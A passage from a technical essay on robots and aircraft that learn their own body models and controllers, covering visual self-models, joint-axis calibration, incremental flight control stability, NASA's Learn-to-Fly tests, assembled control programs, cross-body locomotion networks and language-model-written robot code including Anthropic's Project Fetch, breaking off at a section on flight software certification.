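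Choosing movements by disagreement also has a safety problem. If half the models predict that a movement will topple the robot and half predict that it will stay upright, their predicted tilts differ widely, so the search favours that movement. A designer could exclude any movement that even one model predicts to be dangerous, but this offers little protection at the start, when the models are still mostly guesses.

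### Learning a shape from camera images

A camera provides far more data per movement than two tilt sensors. A visual self-model is a neural network that predicts from the joint angles which points in space the robot's body occupies. In one method, published by Hu, Lin and Lipson in 2025, software turns photographs of the robot in many poses into masks that mark the robot's pixels. Training then adjusts the network until its predictions match the masks. The software recognises the robot by colour, so the method needs a plain white background.

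In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested what happens without one. They 3D-printed an arm with four joints and black moving links, and took 12,000 photographs of it, keeping 2,000 for testing. They scored each mask by intersection over union, the number of pixels shared by the mask and the robot divided by the number covered by either, so a perfect mask scores 1. Against backgrounds of leaves, pigeons and a laboratory, the colour-based masks scored only 0.15 to 0.25.

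Rezvani and colleagues replaced the colour rule with a second network, trained to separate the robot from its background, and the scores rose to between 0.67 and 0.71. They call the laboratory mask "fully accurate", which its score of 0.67 doesn't support. If a mask with that score leaves out as many robot pixels as it includes background pixels, it misses about a fifth of the robot. For the cluttered scenes, they report mask quality but not the error of self-models trained on the masks, so it is unclear how much the missing fifth matters. Training the second network also requires example masks, so someone or something must already have identified the robot in those images.

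Rezvani and colleagues separately tested the effect of image noise by adding blur, scattered black and white pixels, or random variations in brightness. The mean squared error of the predicted shape rose three- to fivefold, which means the typical position error roughly doubled, because this measure squares distances. They then used a Wiener filter for blur, a median filter for the scattered pixels, and a method that averages similar patches of the image for the brightness variations. The mean squared error fell to between 0.0054 and 0.0059, close to its level without noise. A self-model trained on unfiltered noisy images was probably less accurate than a simple nearest-neighbour method, which had a mean squared error of 0.010.

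The clean-up worked partly because the researchers had added the noise themselves and could match the filter to it. A robot outdoors would first have to identify the noise, which could come from dust, vibration and poor light all in the same picture.

### Measuring the joint axes

A network that predicts shape doesn't contain the numbers that arm-control software normally uses, such as the position of each joint's axis. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, presented a self-model that does. It represents the robot's appearance as a cloud of small coloured blobs, each attached to one rigid link. Every joint has a screw axis, which is the line that the joint turns about or slides along. To predict where a blob will be, the software applies the movement of each joint between the base and the blob's link, in order:

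T(q) = exp(ξ₁q₁) exp(ξ₂q₂) … exp(ξₙqₙ).

Here qⱼ is the reading of joint j and ξⱼ is a matrix that describes its axis. Each exponential converts an axis and a reading into a rotation or a slide.

To find an axis, the robot moves one joint and holds the others still while an outside camera tracks a marker on the hand. Suppose the marker rotates by R and its position changes from x to x′. The axis direction ω is the one direction that the rotation leaves unchanged, and a point p on the axis stays where it is, which gives

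Rω = ω and (I − R)p = x′ − Rx,

where I is the identity matrix. For example, a joint turns 90 degrees anticlockwise about a vertical axis and the marker moves, seen from above, from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.4) metres. Solving the equation for p puts the axis at (0.2, 0.1). The calculation doesn't require the shape of the links beyond the joint or the way the marker is attached, because both cancel out.

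The same model provides a controller. Differentiating T gives the Jacobian J, a table of how far the hand moves for each small turn of each joint, much as the table G gives the effect of each motor on the four-rotor aircraft. If the hand is off target by e, the controller changes the joint angles by

Δq = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹e

and repeats until the error is small. The constant λ prevents very large joint movements in poses such as a straight arm, where turning the joints hardly moves the hand outwards.

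On a real arm with six joints, the self-model predicted the marker's position with a median error of 6.4 mm. The manufacturer's model, calibrated with the same observations, had a median error of 11.7 mm and was less accurate in 13 of 15 poses. In reaching, however, the arm missed by a median of 6.0 mm with the self-model and 4.8 mm with the manufacturer's model on the 12 targets for which both gave a usable solution. The two models used different solvers, so it is unclear which is better for control. Marker feedback then reduced the self-model's median reaching error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm over its 14 completed targets.

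Chen and Tan also showed that a self-model can produce good images of an arm and still give the wrong position for its hand. They compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes, which were estimated from images in one model and from hand positions in the other. The two models produced about equally good images, with scores only 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of similarity. But the average error in hand position was 34.19 mm for the model with image-based axes and 2.49 mm for the other. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model's images scored higher.

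The controller's own calculations did not reveal the error either. With both models, the software found joint angles that put the predicted hand about 0.03 mm from the target on average. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, it missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and 2.3 mm with the others. A controller therefore needs an independent measurement of where the hand went to show that its self-model is accurate, because an inaccurate model can still fit the controller's own data. Agreement among Bongard's 15 models does not establish their accuracy either, because all of them could share the same mistake.

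The method still depends on a lot of outside information. People supply the calibrated cameras, the marker and the order in which the links connect, which Bongard's robot had to infer. An operator also had to describe one nearly cylindrical link, whose appearance hardly changes as it turns. The model covers only geometry, without masses, friction or motor strengths, so it can predict where an arm will go but not how much force the movement needs.

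Working out an arm's geometry does not take much data, though. In a separate simulation, Chen and Tan estimated all seven axes of an arm at once, along with the placement of the measuring equipment and the marker, for a total of 34 unknowns. Each measured pose provides six numbers, so the calculation needs at least six poses. Four poses gave unstable answers, and eight brought the error below a millimetre.

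### Fitting a flight model during a fall

The box on the unfamiliar aircraft has to fit a self-model, consisting mainly of G and the lag of the motors, before the aircraft hits the ground. Blaha and colleagues run the motors one at a time. Each motor receives two step commands and then a ramp back down, so that the data cover many thrust levels and rapid changes in rotor speed. Feedback control stays off throughout the 450 milliseconds of excitation.

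The box fits its 52 parameters by recursive least squares, a method that updates its estimates with each new reading without storing old ones. The weight of each reading decays gradually, falling by 63 per cent after 0.2 seconds. The fit needs frequent measurements of each rotor's speed, which racing-drone hardware provides but many other aircraft would not.

The box must then calculate which way the aircraft should point to hover. In the later version by Blaha and colleagues, it searches for a combination of motor commands that produces no turning effect. With four motors and three turning effects to cancel, there is only one such combination, apart from its overall strength. To hover, the aircraft must be oriented so that the resulting push points upwards. An aircraft with six tilted rotors can have many such combinations, so the box chooses the one that needs the least effort. In a simulation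 of such an aircraft, the estimated hover orientation was accurate to within three degrees about each axis.

The feedback gains come from the motors' lag τ, the time a rotor takes to complete 63 per cent of a change in speed. If the rest of the model is correct, the rotation rate responds like a damped spring. Choosing a damping ratio ζ then fixes the gain that converts an error in rotation rate into a demand for angular acceleration:

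D = 1/(4ζ²τ).

With ζ = 0.8 and the fitted lag of about 26 milliseconds, D is 15 per second. The 20-millisecond lag measured on a test bench would have given 19.5 per second.

The 57 successful launches don't rule out a failure rate of about 5 per cent, and they all used the same small aircraft. The tests were controlled: an already tuned controller flew the aircraft upwards and set it spinning before the box took over. To test more designs, Blaha and colleagues simulated 1,000 aircraft with different rotor positions, motor orders and lags, after discarding any that could not hover. The software stabilised all of them, with typical parameter errors below 10 per cent.

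However, the simulation, like the box, omits the effect of air already flowing through the rotors. In the real launches, the fitted maximum rotor speeds were 17 to 28 per cent above the bench value, and the fitted lags were about 30 per cent longer. Blaha and colleagues suggest that airflow may be responsible and conclude that their motor equations probably do not hold in all conditions. The 1,000 simulated successes therefore provide little evidence about this kind of error.

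### How wrong the control effectiveness can be

A single axis is enough to show how much error the control law can tolerate. Suppose the box raises a motor's command by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of its full range, and the angular acceleration changes by 12, 19 and 31 rad/s². If the response is proportional, each change in acceleration a equals bu, where u is the change in command and b is the control effectiveness. The least-squares estimate b̂ is the value that minimises the sum of the squared misfits:

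b̂ = Σua / Σu² = (0.1 × 12 + 0.2 × 19 + 0.3 × 31) / (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 14.3 / 0.14 ≈ 102.

The fitted line passes through the origin because an unchanged command should leave the acceleration unchanged. If the box updates its estimate after every step, the estimates are 120, 100 and 102. After three readings, the estimate is still quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 83 to 121.

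An incremental controller subtracts the measured angular acceleration from the desired one and changes the command by the difference divided by b̂, the estimated effectiveness. *PI(D) tuning for Flight Control Systems via Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (2017) bases this law on the approximation that, over a short enough interval, the change in angular acceleration equals the effectiveness times the change in command. The controller doesn't need a separate model of a steady gust or an off-centre load, because the measured acceleration already includes their effects.

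If the error in acceleration is e, the controller changes the command by e/b̂. The acceleration then changes by (b/b̂)e, which leaves an error of

e_next = (1 − b/b̂)e.

The error shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the ratio of true to estimated effectiveness, b/b̂, must lie between 0 and 2. With an estimate of 102, the possibilities include:

| True effectiveness b | Ratio b/b̂ | Error multiplied by | What happens |
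|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0 | The error disappears in one step |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The error halves at each step |
| 153 | 1.5 | −0.5 | The controller overshoots, but the error halves |
| 255 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Each overshoot is larger than the last |
| −102 | −1 | 2 | The error doubles at each step |

The last row shows a reversed motor that the maker assumed was the right way round. After ten steps the error has grown about a thousandfold, unless the motor reaches its limit first. If the box had measured the reversed motor, it would have found accelerations of −12, −19 and −31 and made an estimate of −102. The ratio would then have been 1, and the reversal would have done no harm.

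An estimate ten times too large makes the controller slow, but an estimate less than half the true value makes it unstable. In the Delft fit, two of the motors had about 2.2 times as much effect on turning about the vertical as the bench values indicated. If the fit was correct, a controller using the bench values would be unstable for those two motors taken alone. But the ratio averaged over all four motors is about 1.5, and the aircraft did fly on the bench values before each test.

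Delay narrows the range. If each acceleration reading is one step old, the controller keeps correcting an error that it has already partly corrected:

e(n+1) = e(n) − (b/b̂) e(n−1).

This loop is stable only when the ratio is between 0 and 1, so even a perfect estimate, which gives a ratio of 1, would leave it oscillating indefinitely. With d steps of delay, the upper limit becomes 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten. According to *Stability and Performance Analysis for SISO Incremental Flight Control* (2020), the method is very susceptible to sensor delay.

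The controller can recover the full range by adding its correction to the command in force when the sensor took the reading, rather than to the latest command. The error then takes longer to shrink, because each correction has to wait for the delay to pass. Blaha and colleagues get much the same result by passing commands and measurements through identical filters. This works only if the box has a good estimate of its delays, including the lag of the motors.

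Those filters are necessary because the gyroscope readings are noisy. The box calculates angular acceleration from the difference between successive readings. If each reading has a random error of 0.01 rad/s and the box takes 2,000 readings a second, the calculated acceleration has a typical error of 28 rad/s². That is nearly as large as the response to the biggest step in the example. A filter removes most of the noise, but it adds delay and makes the aircraft slower to resist disturbances.

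Any remaining noise does the most harm near the upper end of the range. If r is the ratio b/b̂ and each measured acceleration has an independent random error of typical size σ, the controller's reactions to these errors cause a real acceleration error of typical size σ√(r/(2 − r)). This equals σ when the estimate is perfect (r = 1) and 3σ when r is 1.8. Noise can also raise r by making b̂ too small. The Delft box fits its parameters to measured rotor speeds, and random errors in those measurements tend to pull a least-squares estimate towards zero.

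### When the response depends on airspeed

An aeroplane is harder to learn because the effect of its control surfaces depends on its airspeed and its angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project set out to replace wind-tunnel modelling with a model that the aircraft fits in flight. Morelli's *Real-Time Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling for Learn-To-Fly* demonstrates the modelling method on a small, remotely piloted propeller aircraft. The software starts from a list of candidate terms that engineers wrote, such as sideslip angle or roll rate multiplied by flap deflection. It selects the statistically significant terms and fits a coefficient to each, using the aircraft's response to small test movements of the control surfaces.

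Control conflicts with excitation because holding the aircraft steady suppresses the responses needed to estimate the model. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, reports this problem in simulation. When modelling and control ran together, the estimated effects of some control surfaces were wrong by 30 to 50 per cent, and surfaces sometimes oscillated at high frequency. Errors of this size would be well inside the stable range in the one-axis example, but that example assumes that the estimate stays fixed while the controller uses it.

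The engineers stopped the buzzing by changing the list of candidate terms, for example by removing the cube of the angle of attack. Making the controller gentler had not stopped it. The fault was therefore in the fixed part of the generator, which the aircraft could not have corrected by learning. The Delft box avoids the conflict by keeping feedback off while it learns, but an aeroplane that needs longer to learn may not be able to go uncontrolled for that long.

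For the flight tests, *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* lists one powered aeroplane and four gliders, two of them of unconventional design. A human pilot handled takeoff and landing for the powered aeroplane, E1, and could take over from the learning software. E1 followed its waypoints. The researchers then made it unstable in pitch by moving one elevator in response to the angle of attack. In the more unstable of two such flights, the pilot could barely control the aircraft even with almost full stick movements, while the software settled it after a couple of oscillations. The software's initial model came from a different aircraft of similar size, which gave it a head start.

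A simpler controller did less well on E1. It set its gains from the model's values when modelling stopped. Once, it took over at half the target speed, where the control surfaces are weak, so its gains were high. Its roll-rate gain was 0.5, compared with 0.06 on an earlier handover at the target speed. The automatic throttle then accelerated the aircraft. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of airspeed, so doubling the speed makes the surfaces about four times as effective. The aircraft began an unstable roll oscillation and the pilot took over. The learned model could have supplied correct values for the new speed, but Snyder and colleagues explain that the controller did not recalculate them.

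Both flights of the unconventional glider Woodstock ended in loss of control. A tethered balloon released the glider at very low airspeed and an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees, where its initial model was unlikely to be accurate. On the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up. The movable tail rose, struck the structure under the balloon and stopped working, and the glider spiralled upside down to the ground.

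The second glider got clear and began to recover, but it soon had to turn to stay inside the test range, and it stalled. False readings from a faulty altimeter then switched the controller into a landing mode, which assumed that the wings were not stalled. The controller commanded the nose up, which kept the glider stalled until the flight ended. Aerospace America reported "several successful flight tests" for the project, a description that fits E1 but not Woodstock.

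Snyder and colleagues concluded that Learn-to-Fly is feasible but that the system they tested does not work on every aircraft. They write that, ideally, an aircraft would not have to manoeuvre while still learning its dynamics, and they propose a supervisory function that would let it learn enough before it starts to navigate. Such a function could help only if the aircraft has enough height and space to wait and its initial model keeps it under control in the meantime.

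## Generating programs from stored routines, training or language models

The Delft box and the Learn-to-Fly aircraft fit numbers into control laws that people wrote. For a job such as finding a ball and picking it up, the controller also has to select which routine runs when and which sensor feeds it. One way is to assemble the program from stored routines. Another is to train a single neural network on many robot bodies, so that it can control a new one immediately or after a little more training. More recently, researchers have had language models write the code. These methods differ in how much work people must do for each new robot and how much a reviewer can read before the robot moves.

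### Assembling routines by trial and error

In *Learning Generalizable Control Programs* (Hart and Grupen, 2010), a two-armed robot assembles its own programs from a small set of parts called the control basis. Every routine combines a potential function φ, some sensor signals σ and a group of motors τ. The potential function turns the sensor signals into a single number that is lowest at the routine's goal, and the routine moves the motors in the direction that lowers that number.

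The robot had five potential functions. One pulled a measured value towards a target value, like a spring. Another planned paths around obstacles. The other three improved the robot's posture by keeping joints away from their end stops, keeping the arm out of poses where it could hardly move in some direction, and keeping objects where the two cameras could locate them precisely.

A few functions can produce many behaviours because each works with many sensors and motors. If the spring function receives an object's position in the camera image and controls the neck, it keeps the object centred. The same function reaches when it receives the hand's position and controls the arm's motors, and grips when it receives fingertip forces and controls the finger motors.

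At each step, the routine moves the motors by

Δτ = −J⁺φ(σ).

Here J is the change in the potential for each small movement of the motors, and J⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which takes the place of dividing by J when there are several motors. Suppose an object appears 20 degrees from the centre of the image. The spring potential is half the square of the error e, and turning the head by one degree reduces the error by one degree, so J is −e. The head therefore turns by ½e² ÷ e, or half the error, at each step. It turns 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5.

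Correcting half the error at each step gives the loop twice the margin of the one-axis aircraft controller, which tried to remove the whole error in one step. If delays are short, the loop settles as long as the head turns less than four times as far as the software assumes. The software must still have the correct sign for each motor.

Two routines can run together if one has priority:

Δτ = Δτ₁ + N₁Δτ₂.

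The matrix N₁ removes any part of the second movement that would disturb the first. An arm with seven joints has more freedom than it needs to place its hand, so it can use the spare freedom to improve its posture. Hart and Grupen tested this with an object in 25 positions on a table. On average, the arm stayed further from its joint limits when a posture routine ran alongside the reaching routine, at lower priority.

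*The Control Basis API*, by Hart, Sen and colleagues, describes software that builds its menus from the sensors and motors currently available on the robot's network. Each signal has a type, such as a heading, a position, a force or a set of joint angles. When a person or a learning program picks a potential function, the software offers only sensors and motors of a suitable type, so a force can't be fed to a function that needs a position. The type covers neither units nor sign, so the software doesn't catch a position in millimetres where the function needs metres, or a sensor mounted backwards.

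### How the robot learned the order

The learning program treats each routine as being in one of four conditions: not running, without a target, moving or settled. A complete program is then a table that gives the next routine for each combination of conditions. The robot fills in the table by Q-learning, a standard form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a score Φ for each action a in each state s and updates it after every attempt:

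Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + α[r + γ max Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)].

The reward is r, and s′ is the state that follows. Hart and Grupen set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.8. If an action earns a reward of 1 that ends the attempt, its score rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time and to 0.19 the second. The term with γ then passes part of that score back to the actions that led to that action. The robot chose actions at random about a fifth of the time, so it kept trying alternatives.

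The robot received a reward whenever a routine settled while following something outside the robot, such as an object in view or a force on the fingertips. It received no reward for moving its arm to a comfortable position, and it was not told which task to perform. A weakness of this scheme is that "settled" includes any routine that has stopped making progress. If the neck hits its end stop while following an object, the potential stops changing, and the robot receives the same reward as for centring the object.

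The robot, Dexter, had a movable head with two cameras, two arms and two three-fingered hands. In the first stage it could use a routine that tracked bright colours and another that turned the head. The researchers ran ten trials of 50 attempts each and held a brightly coloured object in front of the robot in half of the attempts. Dexter's program came out roughly like this:

1. Try to track a bright object.
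2. If there is none in view, turn the head to a direction where one has appeared before, and try again.
3. Keep tracking until the object is centred.

Dexter's record of useful directions had a large peak straight ahead, where the experimenter held the objects, and a smaller one towards a bright window. Dexter also learned a version that ran both routines at the same time, so that it could stop searching as soon as something appeared. This version showed no statistically significant advantage in the learning trials. Hart and Grupen found a clear advantage only in a simulation without random choices, in which the first search always succeeded.

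In the next stage, Dexter used the whole search program as a single routine and learned to reach for and grip objects in one trial of 25 attempts. By the end, it would look for a bright object, reach for it and close its fingers with a target force of 0.2 newtons at each tip. It could grab objects people presented, but it also reached towards the window and stopped without touching anything. Three more stages of 25 attempts each produced programs for bringing a held object to the other hand, inspecting it and putting it down elsewhere. The small number of attempts is impressive, but a single trial is not enough to estimate how often the learning would fail if repeated.

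### What a reviewer can read in an assembled program

An assembled program is fairly easy to read. Hart and Grupen published Dexter's programs as small diagrams of states and actions, and the robot's choice of hand as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. According to the tree, the robot should use both hands for any object larger than 0.008 cubic metres, about the volume of a ball 25 centimetres across.

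A reviewer who knows how Dexter trained can see that this threshold is nearly arbitrary. The training balls were 10 and 50 centimetres across, so any threshold between the two would have fitted the data. The obvious next step is to test balls about 25 centimetres across. The tree also tests whether the object is moving sideways at more than 0.2 metres per second, although the moving balls in training went at 0.05. Noise in the measured speed might explain this, but a reviewer would want to check. A second tree predicts that Dexter will fail to grip anything more than 1.17 metres in front of it, which a reviewer can compare with the length of its arms.

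People still supply much of what the robot needs. According to Hart and colleagues, the software requires drivers for the sensors, a stable position or force controller for each motor, and the robot's geometry, which it uses to calculate how joint movements affect the hand. The researchers also planned Dexter's training, choosing which routines were available at each stage and where to put the objects, while Dexter worked out the strategy within each stage.

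Stability doesn't carry over automatically to a new robot either. The spring function has a single lowest point, so a routine that uses it should settle if the error is bounded. The function that plans paths around obstacles meets all of Hart and Grupen's conditions for stable control only if the software also rescales its output. Whether the function that keeps the arm easy to move meets them depends on how the robot is built. The stored routines therefore need checking again on each new robot, even if the program that combines them stays the same.

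### One network for robots with different numbers of joints

A policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, and today it is often a neural network. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so one trained on a robot with 12 joints cannot connect to a robot with 18. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a network that applies the same small networks to every joint.

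Each joint j has a description dⱼ, which contains fixed properties of the joint and its motor, and a set of current readings oⱼ. One small network converts the readings into a list of numbers of fixed length. Another uses the description to calculate a weight for each entry in the list. The software adds the weighted lists from all the joints:

z = Σⱼ w(dⱼ) f(oⱼ).

The sum z has the same length however many joints there are. A larger core network combines z with readings for the robot as a whole and produces a summary, h, of the movement to make. A decoder then runs once for each joint and calculates that joint's command from its description, its weighted readings and h.

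The network depends heavily on correct descriptions, because it uses them both to interpret the readings and to calculate the commands. If someone swaps the descriptions of a left and a right hip, the network will use the left hip's description to calculate the right hip's command. The researchers took the descriptions for real robots from their URDF files, so a person had already identified the parts and measured the body.

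To train the network, Ai and colleagues generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees in each leg and how far their joints could move. The researchers first trained a separate expert policy for each robot by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. This took about five days on 160 graphics processors, or a little under one processor-day per robot. They then recorded the experts' behaviour and trained the shared network to imitate it, which took another week on one larger processor.

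The researchers kept about a fifth of the robots out of training for testing. Within each class of robot, training on all the remaining robots instead of 5 per cent of them could double the average score. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at around 100 for the four-legged and six-legged classes, but humanoid scores were still rising when all the training robots were in use. Training on all three classes together raised the average score on unseen robots from 18 to nearly 30.

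More recordings of the same robots did not have this effect. When Ai and colleagues used only 5 per cent of the bodies, or about 40, and increased the number of recordings from each, the score rose little further after a fourfold increase. This is good evidence that the variety of bodies matters, not just the amount of data.

The scores are harder to turn into a safety claim. They combine how well the robot walks with penalties for jittery movement and excessive ground contact, so they don't give the chance of a fall. The average score can also be high even if the network fails completely on a few bodies. The test robots came from the same generator as the training robots, so they are an easier test than a machine from another designer.

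Ai and colleagues tried the network on two commercial robots that were not in the training set, although similar designs were. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones. When the researchers restricted the movement of one rear knee by 20 per cent, it kept walking with a stable limp. The network transferred less well to the humanoid Unitree H1, which walked on flat ground in a laboratory.

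Two robots are a small sample. Within each class, the generator also did not vary some important properties of the simulated bodies: mass distribution, the joints' resistance to motion and actuator type. A robot with a heavy battery on one side could therefore be outside the admissible bodies, even if its joints resembled the simulated ones.

### Working out the body from recent movement

A network can also infer what body it controls from how that body responds, without being given a description. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes a network that the company trained on 100,000 simulated robots. When the network takes over a new robot, it receives no description of the body. The company attributes its adaptation to in-context learning, in which the trained weights stay the same but the input includes a record of recent events.

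In one test, Skild AI shortened the legs of a four-legged robot by attaching each calf to the thigh, which removed four movable joints. The robot stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then swung its thighs widely and walked. A controller trained only for that robot flipped it over. When Skild AI locked a knee in software, the robot tipped forwards at first but walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. It also switched from rolling to walking when the company jammed its wheels.

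In another test, the company started the controller with a four-legged robot standing on its hind legs. The network misidentified the robot as a small humanoid and drove it that way, but its feet were small knobs without ankle motors, and it fell. The company then gave the network a record of the failed attempt, and the robot succeeded on its third try.

These are the company's own descriptions of its videos, and they do not give the number of attempts or the share that failed. They make it plausible that a network can adapt to changes that were absent from its training, but not that it does so reliably. The time a network takes to adapt also matters, because a robot that steps in place for seven seconds usually does no harm, but an aircraft that falls for seven seconds would drop about 240 metres without air resistance.

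The network by Ai and colleagues can keep the same weights on every robot, so engineers can freeze them and test the effect of different descriptions. Skild AI's weights can also stay frozen, but the same robot in the same position may receive different commands depending on what has just happened to it. A test immediately after power-on therefore does little to predict how the robot will behave a minute later.

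### Extra training for each new robot

Handling objects is harder to transfer than walking because the robot must also recognise what is in front of it and follow instructions. Google DeepMind uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Parada (2026) announced the latest family of these models in July 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The family includes a smaller model that runs on the robot itself and, Parada writes, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

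Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's technical summary, gives success rates on robots that were new to it before this extra training:

| Robot and model version | Success with the least data | Success with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, previous version | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101, new version | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate, previous version | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate, new version | 24.4% | 75.6% |

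The new version learns much faster than its predecessor, but its best result is still about one failure in four attempts. The summary doesn't give the number of attempts. The percentages are all consistent with 45 attempts each, and if that is the number, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best success rate runs from about 61 to 86 per cent. The data is measured in hours per task, so a robot that must learn ten tasks may need considerably more than a few hours in total.

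Results for the larger model suggest that the type of movement matters as well as the body. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's review of DeepMind's charts, gives a success rate of 89.6 per cent for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper. With a five-fingered hand, the model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts to seal a plastic bag and 36 per cent to screw in a light bulb. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, another company's summary, gives 92 per cent for unscrewing a bulb with the same hand. Small errors matter more when screwing a bulb in, because the robot has to keep it aligned while turning it.

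Google DeepMind says that the on-device model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. It evaluated the model mainly on standing, two-armed robots. It also recommends adding other protections, including hardware-specific safety mechanisms and separate low-level controllers that avoid collisions. Those protections depend on the robot, so fitting the model to a new robot takes more work than collecting a few hours of examples.

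Because a reviewer can read so little in a trained network, Ai and colleagues plotted their network's internal summary h for each simulated robot. The robots formed separate groups by class and number of knees, with smaller groups inside them. Such a plot can help a tester find a new robot that lies far from every training robot, but it can't show which command the network will send when that robot trips.

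### Asking a language model for code

A language model can produce a more readable program. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Code as Policies* that models trained to complete computer code could also write robot programs from plain English instructions. People give the model a few examples of instructions with the matching code and a list of available functions, such as one that locates an object and one that moves the hand. Google Research's *Robots That Write Their Own Code* describes the resulting programs, which range from pick-and-place routines to feedback rules that push a joint back in proportion to its error.

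Most of the robot-specific work goes into those functions. Someone still has to write and test the function that moves the hand, and give it the right geometry, motor signs and limits for each new robot. The language model combines the functions and sets their input values, much as Dexter combined its routines. It can do this without practice on the robot, but in that case it has not learned from the robot's responses.

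A program can also be limited by what its functions can do. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) avoids this limit by having the language model write a reward, a formula that scores possible movements. A separate optimiser then finds movements that score highly. In tests on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand and arm, this method succeeded on about 90 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a version of Code as Policies that used ready-made skills. On a real arm, it produced movements such as pushing an object without gripping it.

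The drawback is that a reviewer can read the goal in the reward formula but can't tell how the robot will move to reach it. Suppose the reward is highest when a four-legged robot's body is 40 centimetres above the ground. The robot could earn it by standing up or, for a moment, by jumping, and a reviewer might think of both without knowing which the optimiser will produce.

### Connecting a language model to an unfamiliar robot

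In these studies, people had prepared the functions for the model. A harder test is to have people or a language model work out how to connect to a robot themselves. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes such a test, which the AI company ran in August 2025 with a commercial four-legged robot. Eight employees with little robotics experience were split at random into two teams of four, and only one team could use the company's Claude models. Each team's final goal was to program the robot to fetch a beach ball by itself.

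The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and some of the information online was inaccurate. The team without Claude wrongly ruled out the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. With only two teams, the results may partly reflect who was on each, but they indicate that connecting to a robot can take much of the effort.

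The mistakes were mostly about the surroundings or the meaning of a number. In one case, the team with Claude nearly drove its robot into the other team. Its instruction amounted to this:

    move forward at 1.0 metre per second
    wait 5 seconds
    stop

Every line of the program is clear and does what it was meant to do. But the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to catch the robot and switch it off. The team made this error themselves, although a language model could make the same one. A reviewer who read the program without looking at the room would have had no reason to object.

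The same team also wrote a program to plot the robot's position, but it flipped the coordinates. The team tried a different method, which didn't work, then went back and fixed the original. Another program recognised the team's green ball in tests but had trouble when the ball was on green artificial grass. All these programs ran without crashing, so the faults appeared only when somebody compared the results with the real robot.

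Errors in the code's wording are often easier to find. If a language model calls a function that the robot's software does not have, a Python program stops with an error when it reaches that line. This can still be dangerous if the robot is already moving, which is one reason to check generated code before running it. A wrong unit produces no such error. If a program sends a turning rate of 90, meaning degrees per second, to software that expects radians per second, it commands more than 14 turns a second, and the robot will turn as fast as its limits allow.

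In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment without the human teams. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to complete the tasks alone and, like the team without Claude, had got stuck connecting to the robot. The researchers now ran three trials with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

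| | Time for the four tasks both teams completed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The times varied little between trials, apart from one slow attempt at detecting the ball, in which Opus 4.7 chose an outdated detection method and then worked around it. The improvement is large enough that the small number of trials hardly matters for these tasks, but the company was testing its own product.

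Although the robot was unfamiliar to the employees, the model's training data may have included information about it, since it was a commercial product with plenty of information online. A robot with a private or undocumented interface would be a better test of whether a model can work out how to use new hardware. The model would have to rely more on experiments, which are risky because they involve sending commands before their effects are known.

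Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it did not control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand controller brought it back by watching where it went and correcting each push. A researcher with more experience of robots later wrote a program that succeeded, so the robot was capable of the task.

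Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks required the model to control the robot at a low level. The robot's existing software made it walk, so the model did not have to work out how to move each leg. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that a language model can connect to a well-documented robot and write programs that use its existing skills, but it provides no evidence that one could write the fast feedback loop that the falling aircraft needs.

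The researcher approved each command, which offered some protection but was probably not a full review of the code. Opus 4.7 completed five tasks in an average of about 12 minutes. If 1,045 lines is also an average for one trial, it produced about 86 lines a minute, far faster than a person can check them carefully.

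## Why the usual verification process does not fit generated controllers

Airliner software goes through a far slower check than a researcher approving commands one at a time. Its developers normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA. They may propose another way to satisfy the FAA, but nobody has defined one, so the industry generally treats the standard as compulsory. Jacklin explained this in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), when the previous version, DO-178B, was in force. The process assumes that the program is finished before release, but a self-configuring controller's program is not.

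### What fails at each step

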